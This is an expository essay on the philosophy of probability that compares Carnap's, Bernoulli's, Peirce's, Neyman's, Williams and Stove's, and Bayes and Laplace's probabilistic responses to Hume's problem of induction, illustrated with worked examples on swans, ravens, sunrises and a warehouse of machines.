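Carnap also claimed that anyone who knows the world is not uniform can name a k that is certain to have a smaller mean squared error than k = 0. If a population of 1,000 things contains at least one success and one failure, for example, θ is at least 0.001 away from both 0 and 1, so the best k is at least 0.002. The error falls steadily as k rises from zero to its best value, so it must be smaller at k = 0.002 than at k = 0. The proof is sound, but the improvement is tiny. After ten successes in ten, the new estimate is 0.9998 instead of 1. The proof also assumes that there is at least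 one exception. Someone who has seen only white swans can't infer this from the sample, and if all swans are white, the observed-frequency rule makes no error.

Holm draws a more sceptical conclusion. Since nobody knows how uniform the actual world is, the comparison cannot rule out any member of the family, even the one with infinite k, whose user learns nothing from experience. That rule has zero error if θ is exactly one half.

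Lewis tried to narrow the choice of methods with a requirement he called immodesty. Someone who uses a method to estimate the accuracy of all its rivals should find none more accurate, because otherwise they would have reason to switch. Using Carnap's measure, Lewis proved that exactly one member of the family passes this test for any given sample. When the sample is an unbroken run, that member is k = 0, which he had good reason to think unreasonable. Holm reports that Spielman instead concluded that every method in the family passes, which would make the test useless for choosing among them. According to Holm, Lewis later attributed the discrepancy to an approximation in Carnap's formula, and Horwich claimed to prove Spielman's result without that approximation.

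Holm's own suggestion is to set k from the sample. The user works out which k would be best if the whole population had the same proportions as the sample, and recalculates it as new cases come in. Seven successes in ten give a k of about 2.6 and an estimate of 0.63. Holm argues that, with a large enough sample, this does better than almost any fixed k. But for an unbroken run it gives k = 0 and an estimate of 1, so Lewis's complaint about certainty applies to it as well.

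Carnap thought that choosing k was a practical decision, and that a choice could be more or less suitable but not true or false. He compared it to choosing a saw or a car, which the owner can replace if it proves unsatisfactory. He expected people to consider, among other things, how well a method's predictions had turned out. Someone who chooses on that basis expects a method that has done well so far to keep doing well, which is another inference from observed cases to unobserved ones.

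## Accuracy as the success rate of a method

One way to describe the accuracy of a probability estimate is to say how often the method behind it comes close to the truth. A method's track record covers only past cases, but for draws from an urn we can calculate its success rate on future samples, provided that θ stays the same and the draws are independent. The Swiss mathematician Jacob Bernoulli proved the main result before Hume wrote his *Treatise*. The proof appeared in *The Art of Conjecturing* in 1713, eight years after Bernoulli's death.

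### Bernoulli's theorem

Suppose white has probability θ on every draw, and s of n draws come out white. Bernoulli's theorem is the law of large numbers that Yang relies on. For any margin ε greater than zero, the probability that the sample share falls within ε of θ approaches 1 as the number of draws grows:

P(|s/n − θ| < ε) → 1 as n → ∞

Millican gives a short proof that relies on Chebyshev's inequality. Let X be any quantity that varies by chance, with average μ and variance σ². The variance is the average squared distance of X from μ. If X lands at a distance of t or more with probability q, those cases alone contribute at least q × t² to the variance, and no other case can subtract from it. So q × t² cannot exceed σ², which means that

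P(|X − μ| ≥ t) ≤ σ² / t²

The sample share has average θ and variance θ(1 − θ)/n. Putting these into the inequality, with ε as the distance, gives

P(|s/n − θ| ≥ ε) ≤ θ(1 − θ) / (nε²)

The right-hand side shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the probability of landing within the margin approaches 1.

The inequality also gives a sample size. Suppose someone wants a probability of at least 95 per cent that the error will be under 0.01. They don't know θ, but θ(1 − θ) is at most 1/4, its value when θ is one half. So n is large enough if 1/(4n × 0.0001) is at most 0.05, which requires 50,000 draws. This is far more than they need, because Chebyshev's inequality has to hold for every kind of chance quantity. In large samples the share closely follows the normal curve, which has 95 per cent of its area within 1.96 standard deviations of the centre. The standard deviation is the square root of the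 variance, so it is at most √(0.25/n). Setting 1.96 × √(0.25/n) equal to 0.01 gives about 9,600 draws.

Bernoulli wanted a success rate of more than 95 per cent. He called something "morally certain" if its probability is so close to complete certainty that nobody could perceive the difference, and gave 999/1000 as an example. By the normal approximation, a success rate of 999/1000 with the same margin requires about 27,000 draws.

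None of these calculations depends on some values of θ being more likely than others. The guarantee looks like an answer to Hume because it holds whatever the urn contains. Someone who knows nothing about the urn's contents can still know that the share in a sample of 50,000 will very probably be within 0.01 of the true share.

But this is still direct inference, from a fixed θ to possible samples. Hacking (1975), in *The Emergence of Probability*, accepts that Bernoulli proved the theorem rigorously, but says its meaning is another question. People doubted its use even in Bernoulli's lifetime. According to the introduction to *Translations from James Bernoulli*, the philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz argued in letters to Bernoulli against any method of inferring the character of an infinite population from a finite sample.

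### Trusting the method

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce based an account of induction on guarantees of this kind. In *The Probability of Induction* (1878), he wrote that someone who knows what is in a bag of beans can give the probability of drawing a white one. But Peirce thought that a person with only a handful of beans from the bag can't give the probability that the bag has a certain composition, because that would make sense only if there were many bags and some known proportion of them had that composition. Similarly, he thought we could speak of the probability of one arrangement of nature only if universes were "as plenty as blackberries". We can, however, know how trustworthy our procedure is, meaning how often it leads to a true conclusion.

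Peirce saw that this raises a difficulty about single cases. In *The Doctrine of Chances*, from the same year, he imagined a man who must draw one card from one of two packs. One pack has twenty-five red cards and one black, and the other has twenty-five black and one red. A red card brings eternal happiness and a black one eternal misery. Obviously he should choose the mostly red pack, but if probability is only how often a kind of inference succeeds, it's hard to say why, since he will draw only once. Peirce answered that to be logical, people must care about the success of the inferences of everyone in an unlimited community, not only their own. That may give the community a good reason to adopt a policy, but it doesn't give the man a reason to expect a red card.

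In the 1930s the Polish statistician Jerzy Neyman developed the idea into a practical method, the confidence interval. Neyman's "confidence" is coverage, the share of repeated samples in which a method's interval contains the true value of θ, not the probability that θ lies in one particular interval.

To construct a 95 per cent interval, a statistician checks for each possible value of θ whether the observed count would be extreme if that value were the true one. A count is extreme if the probability of a count at least that high, or of one at least that low, is at most 2.5 per cent. The statistician discards the values for which the observed count is extreme, and the remaining values form the interval. The method fails only if it discards the true value, which happens only when the observed count is extreme for that value. The probability of this is at most 5 per cent, so the coverage is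 at least 95 per cent, whatever θ is.

If someone sees ten ravens and all ten are black, the 95 per cent interval excludes every θ for which θ¹⁰ is below 0.025. The remaining values run from 0.69 to 1, as Lee and Pawitan (2020) report in *Popper's falsification and corroboration from the statistical perspectives*. Raising the coverage to 99 per cent widens the interval to 0.59–1. After a thousand ravens, all black, the 95 per cent interval runs from 0.996 to 1. Lee and Pawitan, who go on to argue for complete confidence in general laws, stress that the percentage attached to a traditional interval describes the procedure, not the observed interval.

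### Behaving as if the interval is right

Neyman called the use of such methods "inductive behaviour". Mayo and Cox (2006), in *Frequentist statistics as a theory of inductive inference*, explain that on this view the reasoner *decides* to infer a conclusion, and the probability measures the risk that this inference is wrong. A factory inspector who calculates a 95 per cent interval for each of 10,000 batches can expect about 9,500 or more of the intervals to contain the true value. The inspector can run the factory well on that basis without holding a particular degree of belief about any one batch. Costa, who rejects coverage as an answer to Hume, agrees that it is useful in industrial quality control.

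Mayo and Cox think the long-run error rate can also help to interpret a single set of data. On their principle, data are strong evidence against a hypothesis if they would very probably have fitted the hypothesis better had it been true. They find a similar idea in Neyman's discussion with Carnap. Neyman said it would be "dangerous" to treat a hypothesis as confirmed because it had passed a test that had little chance of detecting an important error. He said the situation would be "radically different" if the test had a good chance of detecting one.

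The ravens illustrate the difference. Suppose one raven in a hundred is not black. A sample of ten would still be all black about 90 per cent of the time, so ten black ravens are hardly evidence against this hypothesis. A sample of a thousand would be all black less than once in 20,000 times, so a thousand black ravens are strong evidence against it. This improves on the bare error rate because it explains why *these* thousand ravens matter. But strong evidence against a hypothesis doesn't by itself make the hypothesis improbable. Mayo and Cox don't claim that it does, because their theory assigns no probabilities to hypotheses. A probabilistic answer to Hume needs a conclusion that is probable given what has been observed.

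### The Williams-Stove argument

The American philosopher Donald Cary Williams claimed in *The Ground of Induction* (1947) that such a conclusion follows from the success rate by simple logic. The Australian philosopher David Stove defended and developed the argument in *The Rationality of Induction* (1986).

The argument uses the statistical syllogism, a pattern of inference that Campbell and Franklin (2004), in *Randomness and the Justification of Induction*, trace to Peirce. If someone about to take a ball from a barrel knows only that 99 of its 100 balls are red, they should be 99 per cent confident that the ball will be red, and few people object to this inference.

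Williams applied the same pattern to whole samples. Suppose six swans in a population of ten are white. There are 252 ways to pick five of the ten. In 120 of these samples exactly three swans are white, the same share as in the population, and in another 120 either two or four are white. So 240 of the 252 samples, about 95 per cent, have a share of white swans within 0.2 of the true share. This can be checked by counting the possible samples, without observing any swans. Larger samples match the population much more closely. Millican reports that Williams used samples of 10,000 from a population of perhaps a million. At least 95 per cent of those possible samples match the population to within one percentage point, whatever the population is like.

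Williams then imagined collecting all the possible samples in one barrel, which he called the hyper-population. Observing 10,000 ravens is like drawing one sample from this barrel. If 9,500 of those ravens are black, the argument runs as follows.

1. At least 95 per cent of samples of 10,000 match their population to within one percentage point.
2. These ravens are a sample of 10,000.
3. So there is a probability of at least 95 per cent that this sample matches its population.
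4. In this sample, 95 per cent of the ravens are black.
5. So there is a probability of at least 95 per cent that between 94 and 96 per cent of all ravens are black.

According to *An Argument By Stove Against Inductive Scepticism*, this reasoning is appealing because it tries to exploit the gap in Hume's argument. Step 1 is pure mathematics and does not assume that nature is uniform, and the conclusion is only probable. Williams also claimed to avoid inverse inference. Some early critics suspected that the move from step 3 to step 5 relies on a hidden use of Bayes's theorem, but Williams said it was only arithmetic. If the sample share is within one point of the population share, then the population share is within one point of the sample share.

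### Does the sample have to be random?

Many critics have replied that the argument works only for random samples. Campbell and Franklin quote a review by Marcus Giaquinto, who imagined that a high proportion of ravens are not black but live in remote places where people rarely see them. Most possible samples would still match the raven population, but the samples birdwatchers collect would not, because nearly all their ravens would come from accessible places. Indurkhya (1990), in *Some remarks on the rationality of induction*, argues that Stove's proof depends on an unstated assumption about randomness, and that Hume's thesis survives once this assumption is made explicit.

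Campbell and Franklin reply that we need only have no reason to think a sample biased, and don't need to know that it is unbiased. Suppose a dog fetches a ball from the barrel with 99 red balls. If we know that its trainer taught it to avoid red balls, we should not expect a red one. But we don't have to rule out secret training before expecting a red ball, since the dog might equally have learned to avoid any other colour. They argue that the same goes for samples, because most possible samples are representative.

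Campbell and Franklin support this by comparing two inferences. Someone who insists on randomness presumably reasons that most large random samples match their population, that this is a large random sample, and that it therefore probably matches. Williams reasons the same way but leaves out the condition that the samples are random. Campbell and Franklin can see no difference in form, so if one inference is good, the other must be too.

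Campbell and Franklin also answer scientists who randomise their experiments. A researcher comparing two varieties of seed assigns them to plots at random because soil often varies across a field. The researcher does not randomise the colours of the seed packets, although packet colour could conceivably affect growth. Randomising protects against biases that experience has given us some reason to suspect, and they think the bare possibility of a bias is not such a reason.

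This reply is persuasive about the barrel, but it changes what the probability means. When a random device selects the samples, 95 per cent is a physical success rate, because about 95 in every 100 samples drawn that way will match. Without the device, nobody knows the success rate. Campbell and Franklin give the example of someone whose method is always to take out ball number 85, which always succeeds if that ball is red and always fails otherwise. They say we should still be confident of getting a red ball, and that by "odds" and "chances" they mean what it is reasonable to believe, not frequencies. That may be right, but it is no longer Peirce's idea that we can trust an induction because its method usually succeeds. Their argument relies on treating every possible sample as equally likely to be the one we have, because we know no reason to favour any of them.

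Millican makes the same objection about time instead of geography. All observed samples come from the past, but Hume is interested in predictions about the future. The hyper-population includes samples containing future ravens, and nobody could have drawn any of those. Millican concludes that Williams has justified an inference from a sample to a population only when the sample is drawn at random from the whole population, and that this does not justify induction.

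Campbell and Franklin discuss a similar objection from Indurkhya, who thinks a sample must include both past and future cases to support predictions. They answer that there is no a priori reason to expect samples from a single period to be unrepresentative, and that most generalisations from such samples have held up. For example, grass is still green and fire still burns. The second point doesn't answer Hume, because it is another appeal to past success. The first is harder to dismiss, but Hume was asking for a reason to expect the future to resemble the past, and the lack of a reason to expect a difference doesn't provide one.

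### "Usually right" and "probably right this time"

Even when a sample is perfectly random, Bernoulli's theorem shows only that it is *usually right* to say that the sample matches its population, not that this is *credible on each occasion*. A method can be right 95 per cent of the time even though there are some samples after which it is almost certainly wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes this point to Hacking and says that Patrick Maher has argued along similar lines. On this view, Williams and Stove switch from the first sense of "highly probable" to the second in the last step of their argument.

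The two senses of accuracy are easy to confuse because they agree until someone looks at the sample. If a random device is about to pick 10,000 ravens, it is reasonable to be 95 per cent confident that they will match the population. Once we have counted them and found that 95 per cent are black, our confidence should depend on how often samples with that share of black ravens match their populations. The success rate for all samples doesn't determine this. We therefore have to choose a reference class for the sample, as we did for patients.

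Williams was right that the last move is arithmetic, in that it preserves the probability in step 3. But step 4 adds new information, and the argument gives no reason why that information should leave the probability unchanged.

### A thousand machines

For example, a warehouse holds 1,000 machines that look alike. Of these, 999 succeed with probability 0.9 on each run, and the other always succeeds. A worker picks a machine at random and runs it 59 times, and it succeeds every time. Peirce said we could talk about the probability of an arrangement of nature if there were plenty of universes to choose from. Here there are plenty of machines, in known proportions, so we can calculate the probability that the worker picked the one that always succeeds.

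The worker uses a one-sided 95 per cent interval, which puts the whole 5 per cent risk of error at the lower end. After n successes and no failures, the interval starts at the value whose nth power is 0.05. For 59 successes this value is 0.95, so the interval runs from 0.95 to 1 and contains the machine's true probability of success only if the machine is the perfect one.

An ordinary machine succeeds 59 times in a row with probability 0.9⁵⁹, or about 0.002. That is rare, but there are 999 ordinary machines and only one perfect one. The probability that the worker has the perfect machine is

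0.001 / (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.9⁵⁹) ≈ 0.33

So the chance that this 95 per cent interval contains the true value is about one third.

The method's coverage is correct. The table gives the average results we would get if workers repeated the whole procedure a million times, picking a machine at random each time.

| Successes in 59 runs | How many times out of a million | Intervals that contain the true value |
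|---|---|---|
| 59 | 2,995 | 1,000 |
| 58 | 13,076 | 0 |
| 57 or fewer | 983,929 | 983,929 |

Overall, about 98.5 per cent of the intervals contain the true value, more than the stated 95 per cent. But all the errors come after the two best results. After 58 successes and one failure, the interval starts at about 0.92. It is certain to be wrong, because it excludes the ordinary machines' value of 0.9 and a perfect machine would not have failed.

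The worker picked the machine at random and the trials are independent, so a biased sample does not explain the problem. For a run of any length, there could be a warehouse in which perfect machines are so rare that the interval after an unbroken run is probably wrong.

Campbell and Franklin could fairly object that the calculation uses information about the warehouse that gives the worker a reason to doubt the sample. They recommend high confidence only to people with no such reason. Suppose instead that the worker knows nothing about the stock. If half the machines are perfect and the rest succeed with probability 0.9, the probability that the interval is right after 59 successes is about 99.8 per cent. If none are perfect, it is zero. The coverage is at least 95 per cent in every case, so the worker cannot use it to choose between these figures or to justify 95 per cent as a compromise.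 To do that, the worker needs a prior, which Williams had hoped to do without.

Ordinary predictions suffer less. In the original warehouse, the probability that the machine will succeed on its next run is still about 0.93, because even the ordinary machines are good. The worker's only serious mistake is to conclude that this machine's success rate is probably above 0.95.

Some statisticians still want to use the coverage rate as the probability that an observed interval contains θ. Bickel (2017), in *A frequentist framework of inductive reasoning*, defends this with a betting game in which a reasoner publishes odds on hypotheses about θ and accepts whatever bets an opponent chooses. Bickel proves that, for a suitable class of problems, only odds that match the coverage rates minimize the reasoner's worst-case expected loss.

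This gives someone who must publish odds without knowing θ a reason to set them that way. But the expected loss is an average over all possible samples, so the proof is again about performance in repeated use. In the warehouse, an opponent who knew the stock could wait for unbroken runs and then bet against the interval. At odds based on 95 per cent, the opponent would risk $5 to win $95 and would win about two times in three. Bickel's framework lets a reasoner combine the coverage rates with earlier knowledge, but this would protect a casino only if it also knew the stock.

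### Yang's reading of the theorem

Yang equates the probability in Bernoulli's theorem with confidence, meaning a posterior probability from a uniform prior, but the two are different. Bernoulli's probability depends on the unknown value of θ. With ten swans and a margin of 0.1, it is about 0.66 if θ is 0.5, 0.93 if θ is 0.9, and 1 if θ is 1. Yang's confidence depends instead on how many of the swans turn out to be white. If all ten are white, the confidence that θ is between 0.9 and 1 is 68.6 per cent.

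The two can be confused because their values are often close. After 59 successes in a row, Yang's formula gives 95.4 per cent confidence that θ is above 0.95, almost the same figure as Neyman's. But someone who draws a machine at random from the warehouse and sees 59 successes in a row has only a one-third chance of having drawn one with θ above 0.95.

Yang could reply that the theorem is about what happens as the number of trials grows without limit, and that 59 is a small number. More trials do help in the warehouse. After 100 successes in a row, the probability that the machine is the perfect one rises to about 97 per cent. But if only one machine in a million were perfect, that probability would still be less than 4 per cent. The number of trials needed therefore depends on the mix of machines in the warehouse, which the theorem doesn't specify. Hume's question is about people with finite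 records, who can't learn from the limit alone whether they have seen enough trials.

In Yang's account, θ is fixed and the uniform prior serves only to define confidence. But without that prior, Bernoulli's theorem gives no probability that θ lies near the observed share. For an unbroken run, the prior makes the theorem unnecessary, because the formula 1 − aⁿ⁺¹ already approaches 1 as n grows. Yang therefore has to defend the uniform prior on grounds other than the theorem.

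## Accuracy as the probability of the true value, given the data

Bayes asked how probable it is that θ lies between two chosen values, given the one record a person has. Coverage describes a method's results over many samples. Price had high hopes for Bayes's answer. In 1764 he had fifty separate copies of the essay printed with a new title, which promised a way to work out the "Exact Probability of All Conclusions founded on Induction".

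Stigler (2013), in *The True Title of Bayes's Essay*, admits that even a charitable reading of the essay would not support such a large claim, but takes the title as a clue to Price's aims. Besides the argument about induction, Hume's *Enquiry* contained an essay on miracles, in which he argued that a report of a dead man returning to life is more likely to be false than true, because all our experience is against it. Price attacked that essay in a 1767 book, using Bayes's results and repeating the wording of the 1764 title. Stigler concludes that Price almost certainly had Hume in mind from the start.

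Bayes may have done so too, but Stigler calls this the most speculative step in the story. Bayes's essay never mentions Hume, and most of Bayes's notes are lost. The main evidence is the timing. Hume's *Enquiry* came out in 1748. Zabell (1989), in *The Rule of Succession*, cites a notebook in which Bayes proved one of the essay's rules between July 1746 and the end of 1749. In 1749 the philosopher David Hartley wrote that an "ingenious Friend" had shown him a solution to the inverse problem. Zabell suggests that Bayes may have answered the *Enquiry* within a year of its publication.

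Diniz and Bellhouse (2022), in *Mr. Bayes and the classics*, think the dates make this unlikely. Hume's book appeared in April 1748 and Hartley's went to the printer in December. If Bayes was the friend, he had at most eight months to read Hume, solve the problem and tell Hartley. They think he came to the problem by studying De Moivre's textbook on probability, but concede that he could have met Hume's argument about induction earlier, in the *Treatise*.

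Price's reply on miracles does not address Hume's doubts about induction. According to Stigler (2018), in *Richard Price, the First Bayesian*, Price argued on Hume's own terms, by reasoning from experience. He assumed that a million regular tides make the next one probable, and calculated that they still leave an appreciable chance that the tide will fail some day. Hume wrote to him that the argument was "new and plausible and ingenious, and perhaps solid", but that he needed more time to judge it. Someone who doubts induction altogether would still ask where Price's probabilities come from.

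### Bayes's table

Bayes imagined a square table, often pictured as a billiard table, so level that a ball thrown onto it is equally likely to stop anywhere. Someone throws one ball and draws a line across the table through the point where it stops. They then throw another ball n times and count a success each time it stops to the left of the line. An observer who learns only the number of successes, s, has to guess where the line is.

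If the table is one unit wide and the line is a distance θ from the left edge, each later throw succeeds with probability θ. The first throw fixes θ for all later throws. The uniform prior for θ is a physical fact about the table here, because the first ball was equally likely to stop anywhere.

Bayes's theorem multiplies the prior by the likelihood, and a uniform prior leaves the shape of the likelihood unchanged. The posterior for θ therefore follows the curve xˢ(1 − x)ⁿ⁻ˢ, and

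P(θ is between a and b, given s successes in n) = (area under the curve from a to b) / (area under the curve from 0 to 1)

To find the whole area, we can ask how probable each value of s was before anyone threw a ball. All n + 1 balls stop at random places, so the first ball is equally likely to be the furthest left, the second from the left, and so on. It has exactly s balls to its left in one of these n + 1 equally likely positions. Each number of successes from 0 to n therefore has probability 1/(n + 1). By the binomial formula, this probability is also n!/(s!(n − s)!) times the whole area, so

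whole area = s! (n − s)! / (n + 1)!

The probability that the next throw succeeds is the average of θ, weighted by the posterior. Weighting by θ multiplies the curve by x, which has the same effect on the area as adding one to both s and n. Dividing the new area by the old one gives

(s + 1)! (n − s)! / (n + 2)! × (n + 1)! / (s! (n − s)!) = (s + 1)/(n + 2)

This is Laplace's rule of succession. Bayes's essay had little immediate influence, and most mathematicians learned the method from Laplace, who seems to have found it independently. Stigler (1986), in *Laplace's 1774 Memoir on Inverse Probability*, describes that memoir as the first widely read account of the subject.

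The same rule holds for a finite population. Suppose an urn contains a known number of balls, every possible number of white ones is equally probable, and we draw without replacement. If the first m balls are all white, the probability that the next is white is (m + 1)/(m + 2), however many balls the urn held. Zabell traces this result to the Swiss mathematicians Pierre Prevost and Simon L'Huilier in 1799. The result applies to a birdwatcher who tags each swan to avoid counting it twice. It also does not require a physical probability that a swan is white, since the unknown quantity is the proportion of white swans.

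### Price's worked cases

Bayes gave no numerical examples, so Price worked some out for the appendix. If an event has happened ten times and never failed, the probability that θ lies between 2/3 and 16/17 is almost exactly one half. After a million successes, the probability is about 0.46 that the odds in favour of the event are more than 1,600,000 to 1, and about 0.49 that they are less than 1,400,000 to 1.

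For mixed records, the uniform prior pulls the answers towards one half. When Price's lottery-watcher has heard ten blanks and one prize, the probability that the lottery has fewer than nine blanks to each prize is still 0.66. After 100 blanks and ten prizes, it falls to 0.44.

Price did not think the method could start from complete ignorance. Someone who throws a die with an unknown and perhaps enormous number of sides has no reason to expect any particular side, and any side named in advance would be extremely improbable. The first throw shows only that the die has the side that came up. Price therefore started counting with the second throw, and he treated the sun the same way. A newcomer to the world who has seen ten sunrises has seen the sun *return* nine times, so n is 9.

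Stigler compares this to the modern problem of testing a hypothesis on the data that suggested it. After a million sunrises, it hardly matters whether we count the observation that suggested the hypothesis, but after one sunrise the rule of succession gives 2/3 if we count it and 1/2 if we don't. The Victorian economist William Stanley Jevons applied the rule to someone who sees a shark for the first time and notices a pilot fish swimming beside it. In the first edition of his book, he gave odds of 1 to 1 that the next shark would have one too. In the second he gave odds of 2 to 1 and didn't explain the change. The logician John Venn asked which features of the event had to recur, such as whether the fish had to be in front of the shark, at the same distance, or in the same ocean.

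Price also calculated that after a million returns of the sun, the odds are about 2 to the millionth power to 1 that θ is above one half, meaning that another return is likely. Under the rule of succession, the odds that the sun will return the next time are only about a million to 1. Both figures come from the same posterior, but they are odds on different propositions. In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*, a translation of a work first published in 1814, Laplace (1902) criticised the naturalist Buffon for giving odds as enormous as the first figure for the sunrise itself.

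### Does Yang's method differ from Laplace's?

Yang's formula for confidence is the posterior from the table, which Bayes extended to any unknown event in his tenth proposition. Yang accepts that the rule of succession uses the same uniform prior, but thinks that he and Laplace are describing different experiments. In Laplace's experiment, as Yang describes it, someone picks a new probability at random before every draw, fills the urn to match, and takes out one ball. Yang objects that a hundred sunrises in a row would then be very rare, although the sun has risen every day for millions of years.

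That would be true of the experiment he describes. If someone picked a new θ for each draw, every draw would have an overall probability of one half of being white, whatever had happened before. A hundred white balls in a row would have probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 8 in 10³¹. But the rule of succession would not hold either, because it uses past draws to predict the next one. Laplace considered changing the coin at every throw, and wrote that then "the past can shed no light upon the future".

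In Laplace's experiment, θ is drawn once, as on Bayes's table. Zabell describes it as picking a probability at random and then repeatedly tossing a coin with that probability. In the version in Cut the Knot's *Laplace's Rule of Succession*, the experimenter chooses one urn at random from a row and takes every ball from it. A hundred successes in a row then have a prior probability of 1/101.

That is still less than one per cent, but every other number of successes in a hundred trials has the same probability. Yang's formula also depends on this figure, because the whole area under his curve for an unbroken run is 1/(n + 1). If the improbability of a long run of sunrises refuted Laplace's model, it would refute Yang's too.

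Yang's complaint has some merit, though. Suppose a prior gives probability one half to the hypothesis that the sun never fails and spreads the other half evenly over θ. Under this prior, a hundred sunrises in a row have a probability of about 0.505, which is 51 times the 1/101 under the uniform prior. The record therefore favours this prior over the uniform one. But that is a reason to choose a different prior, and Yang keeps the uniform one.

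His better reply is that the uniform prior serves only to define confidence, which he calls "a subjective criterion of evaluation". He says that θ is not drawn at random but has a fixed value that we don't know. This point does not separate him from Laplace, who also wrote of an unknown probability. A Bayesian can use a prior to express a degree of belief without thinking that θ was drawn at random.

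The idea of a yardstick deserves more credit, because a convention can be useful without being true. Maps, for example, give heights above sea level even though nobody thinks the ground starts there. Scientists could agree to score all their evidence from a uniform starting point. Two laboratories with the same record would then report the same score, and a longer unbroken run would always score higher. This would make records easier to compare, whatever anyone believed beforehand.

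Yang defines confidence as the probability that the true value lies in the interval. This is a stronger claim than treating a score of 95.1 per cent as a convention, which someone can accept without being 95.1 per cent sure of anything. He uses his definition to correct the expectations of the turkey in a story of Bertrand Russell's, which a farmer feeds every morning until he kills it at Thanksgiving. Yang says that after two months the turkey should have been only 45.8 per cent confident that its probability of being fed was above 0.99, and that its death was therefore no surprise. Since he is using confidence to advise what to expect, he has to explain why anyone's expectations should start from a uniform prior.

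### Knowing nothing about θ

Bayes worried about this himself. According to Price, he first thought that if we know nothing about an event, its probability must be equally likely to lie in any two ranges of the same width. He later decided that some people might not find this reasonable. He therefore proved his result for the table, where the uniform prior is part of the set-up, and put his reasons for extending it to other unknown events in a separate note.

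Laplace's justification was what philosophers now call the principle of indifference: if we have no reason to favour one possibility over another, we should give them equal probabilities. The principle runs into difficulty because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, there is often more than one way to divide up the possibilities.

Suppose one person knows nothing about θ, the probability that a swan is white, and so gives it a uniform prior. Another person thinks about pairs of swans. If successive swans are independent, the probability that neither swan in a pair is white is (1 − θ)². The second person knows nothing about this number either, and so gives it a uniform prior. The probability that θ is above some value a is then 1 − a for the first person and (1 − a)² for the second. The second person's prior for θ is a Beta(1,2) distribution, which is what the first person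 would have after seeing one swan that wasn't white.

After n white swans and no others, the second person's probability that θ is above a is

1 − aⁿ⁺¹ × (1 + (n + 1)(1 − a))

After n white swans, the first person gives a probability of 1 − aⁿ⁺¹ to a value above a. After 60 white swans, the first person gives a probability of 45.8 per cent to a value above 0.99, and the second gives it 12.8 per cent. The table compares them with someone who uses Jeffreys's prior and someone who treats every possible *sequence* of colours as equally probable.

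| Starting point | θ above 0.99, before any swans | after 60 white swans | after 300 | after 1,000 | Next swan white, after 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jeffreys's prior | 6.4% | 72.9% | 98.6% | over 99.9% | 0.992 |
| Uniform over θ | 1% | 45.8% | 95.1% | over 99.9% | 0.984 |
| Uniform over (1 − θ)² | 0.01% | 12.8% | 80.5% | over 99.9% | 0.968 |
| Uniform over sequences | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

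Bayes's note contains a better argument than simple indifference about θ. He says that if we know nothing about an event, we have no reason to expect it to happen any one number of times rather than another. With two swans, the uniform prior gives a probability of one third each to zero, one and two white ones. The Beta(1,2) prior gives 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. So Bayes would say that someone with the Beta(1,2) prior is not ignorant, because they already expect white swans to be uncommon. The uniform prior is the only prior for θ that makes every count equally probable for every number of trials. Bayes's argument is also about counts, which people can observe, unlike θ.

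Bayes is indifferent over counts, but someone could with as much right be indifferent over sequences, saying that they have no reason to expect any one sequence rather than another. Two swans can be white and white, white and other, other and white, or other and other. If each of these four sequences has a probability of one quarter, then exactly one white swan is twice as probable as two.

That person never learns anything. Once they have seen 60 white swans, only two sequences of 61 are left, one ending in a white swan and the other not. The two were equally probable at the start and still are, so the probability that the next swan is white is one half, as it would be after a million white swans. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy connects this with the "no-free-lunch" theorems in machine learning, by which any learning algorithm has an expected error rate of one half if all possible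 future sequences are equally probable. The theorems are a problem for the philosopher Roger White's suggestion that induction would fail only in a small fraction of the possible cases, because it fails as often as it succeeds if we count sequences.

The same ambiguity affects one of Laplace's own examples. An urn holds two balls, and two draws, with the ball put back after each, both give white. Laplace treats one white ball and two white balls as equally probable beforehand, and finds a probability of 9/10 that the next draw is white. If instead each ball separately was as likely to be white as black, one of each colour is twice as probable beforehand as two white balls, because it can come about in two ways, and the probability drops to 5/6. The difference grows with the number of balls. With a million balls, under the second assumption, it is nearly certain beforehand that about half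 are white, and one white draw raises the probability of another from 0.5 to only 0.5000005.

So Bayes's prior favors learning from experience over ignoring it. Before anyone has seen a swan, it gives a probability of 2/3 that the first two swans will be both white or both not white. This is a mild version of the uniformity principle, and it comes from an assumption about which possibilities to treat as equally probable.

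### A privileged prior?

Michael Huemer has tried to rescue the principle of indifference by proposing that we apply it only at "the most explanatorily basic level", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports. A coin's bias helps to explain how its tosses come out, but the tosses do not explain the bias. Likewise, the physical probability θ of a swan being white would help to explain the colours of particular swans. We should therefore be indifferent over values of θ, which gives the uniform prior and the rule of succession. Huemer's rule also excludes indifference over (1 − θ)², the quantity used in the argument about pairs of swans, because (1 − θ)² depends on θ and not the other way round.

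This answer is attractive because it gives a reason, without appealing to past success, for treating probabilities differently from sequences. But it requires physical probabilities to exist in addition to the events. Many philosophers think, in what is called the Humean view, that laws of nature and physical probabilities only summarise what happens. Huemer accepts that on this view the individual events are more basic, so a person who applies indifference to sequences of them never learns from experience. His solution is therefore available only to people who already reject a large part of Hume's philosophy.

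Huemer's rule may be hard to apply even for those who accept it, because the most basic explanatory level may be hard to identify. Suppose that swans mate at random and that a swan is white unless it inherits a certain gene variant from both parents. If that variant makes up a share q of the copies of the gene in the population, then θ is 1 − q². Here q explains θ, so by Huemer's rule we should be indifferent over q. After 60 white swans, the probability that θ is above 0.99 is then about 73 per cent, compared with 45.8 per cent if we are indifferent over θ. The gene is invented, but something in the biology of swans does explain how often they are white, and someone who doesn't know what it is can't know which prior to use under the rule.

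According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers have largely given up looking for a prior that reason alone requires. Many prefer the subjectivist approach of Frank Ramsey, Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage, who held that a person's probabilities need only obey the rules of probability. A prior can then express opinion or background knowledge, and no prior is unreasonable in itself. The biologist who knows about the gene and the birdwatcher who doesn't can start from different priors without either making a mistake.

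The subjectivist approach fits how people reason about bent coins and new medicines, but it does not answer Hume the way Price promised in his title. The person who considers every sequence equally probable has also obeyed every rule of probability, so a subjectivist can show them what their opinions imply about the next swan but cannot call those opinions irrational.

### How far more data can settle it

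Subjectivists often reply that the choice of prior matters less as evidence accumulates. The table shows this for the three priors that allow learning from the data. Their results differ sharply after 60 swans, but after a thousand, all three give a probability of more than 99.9 per cent that the true value is above 0.99.

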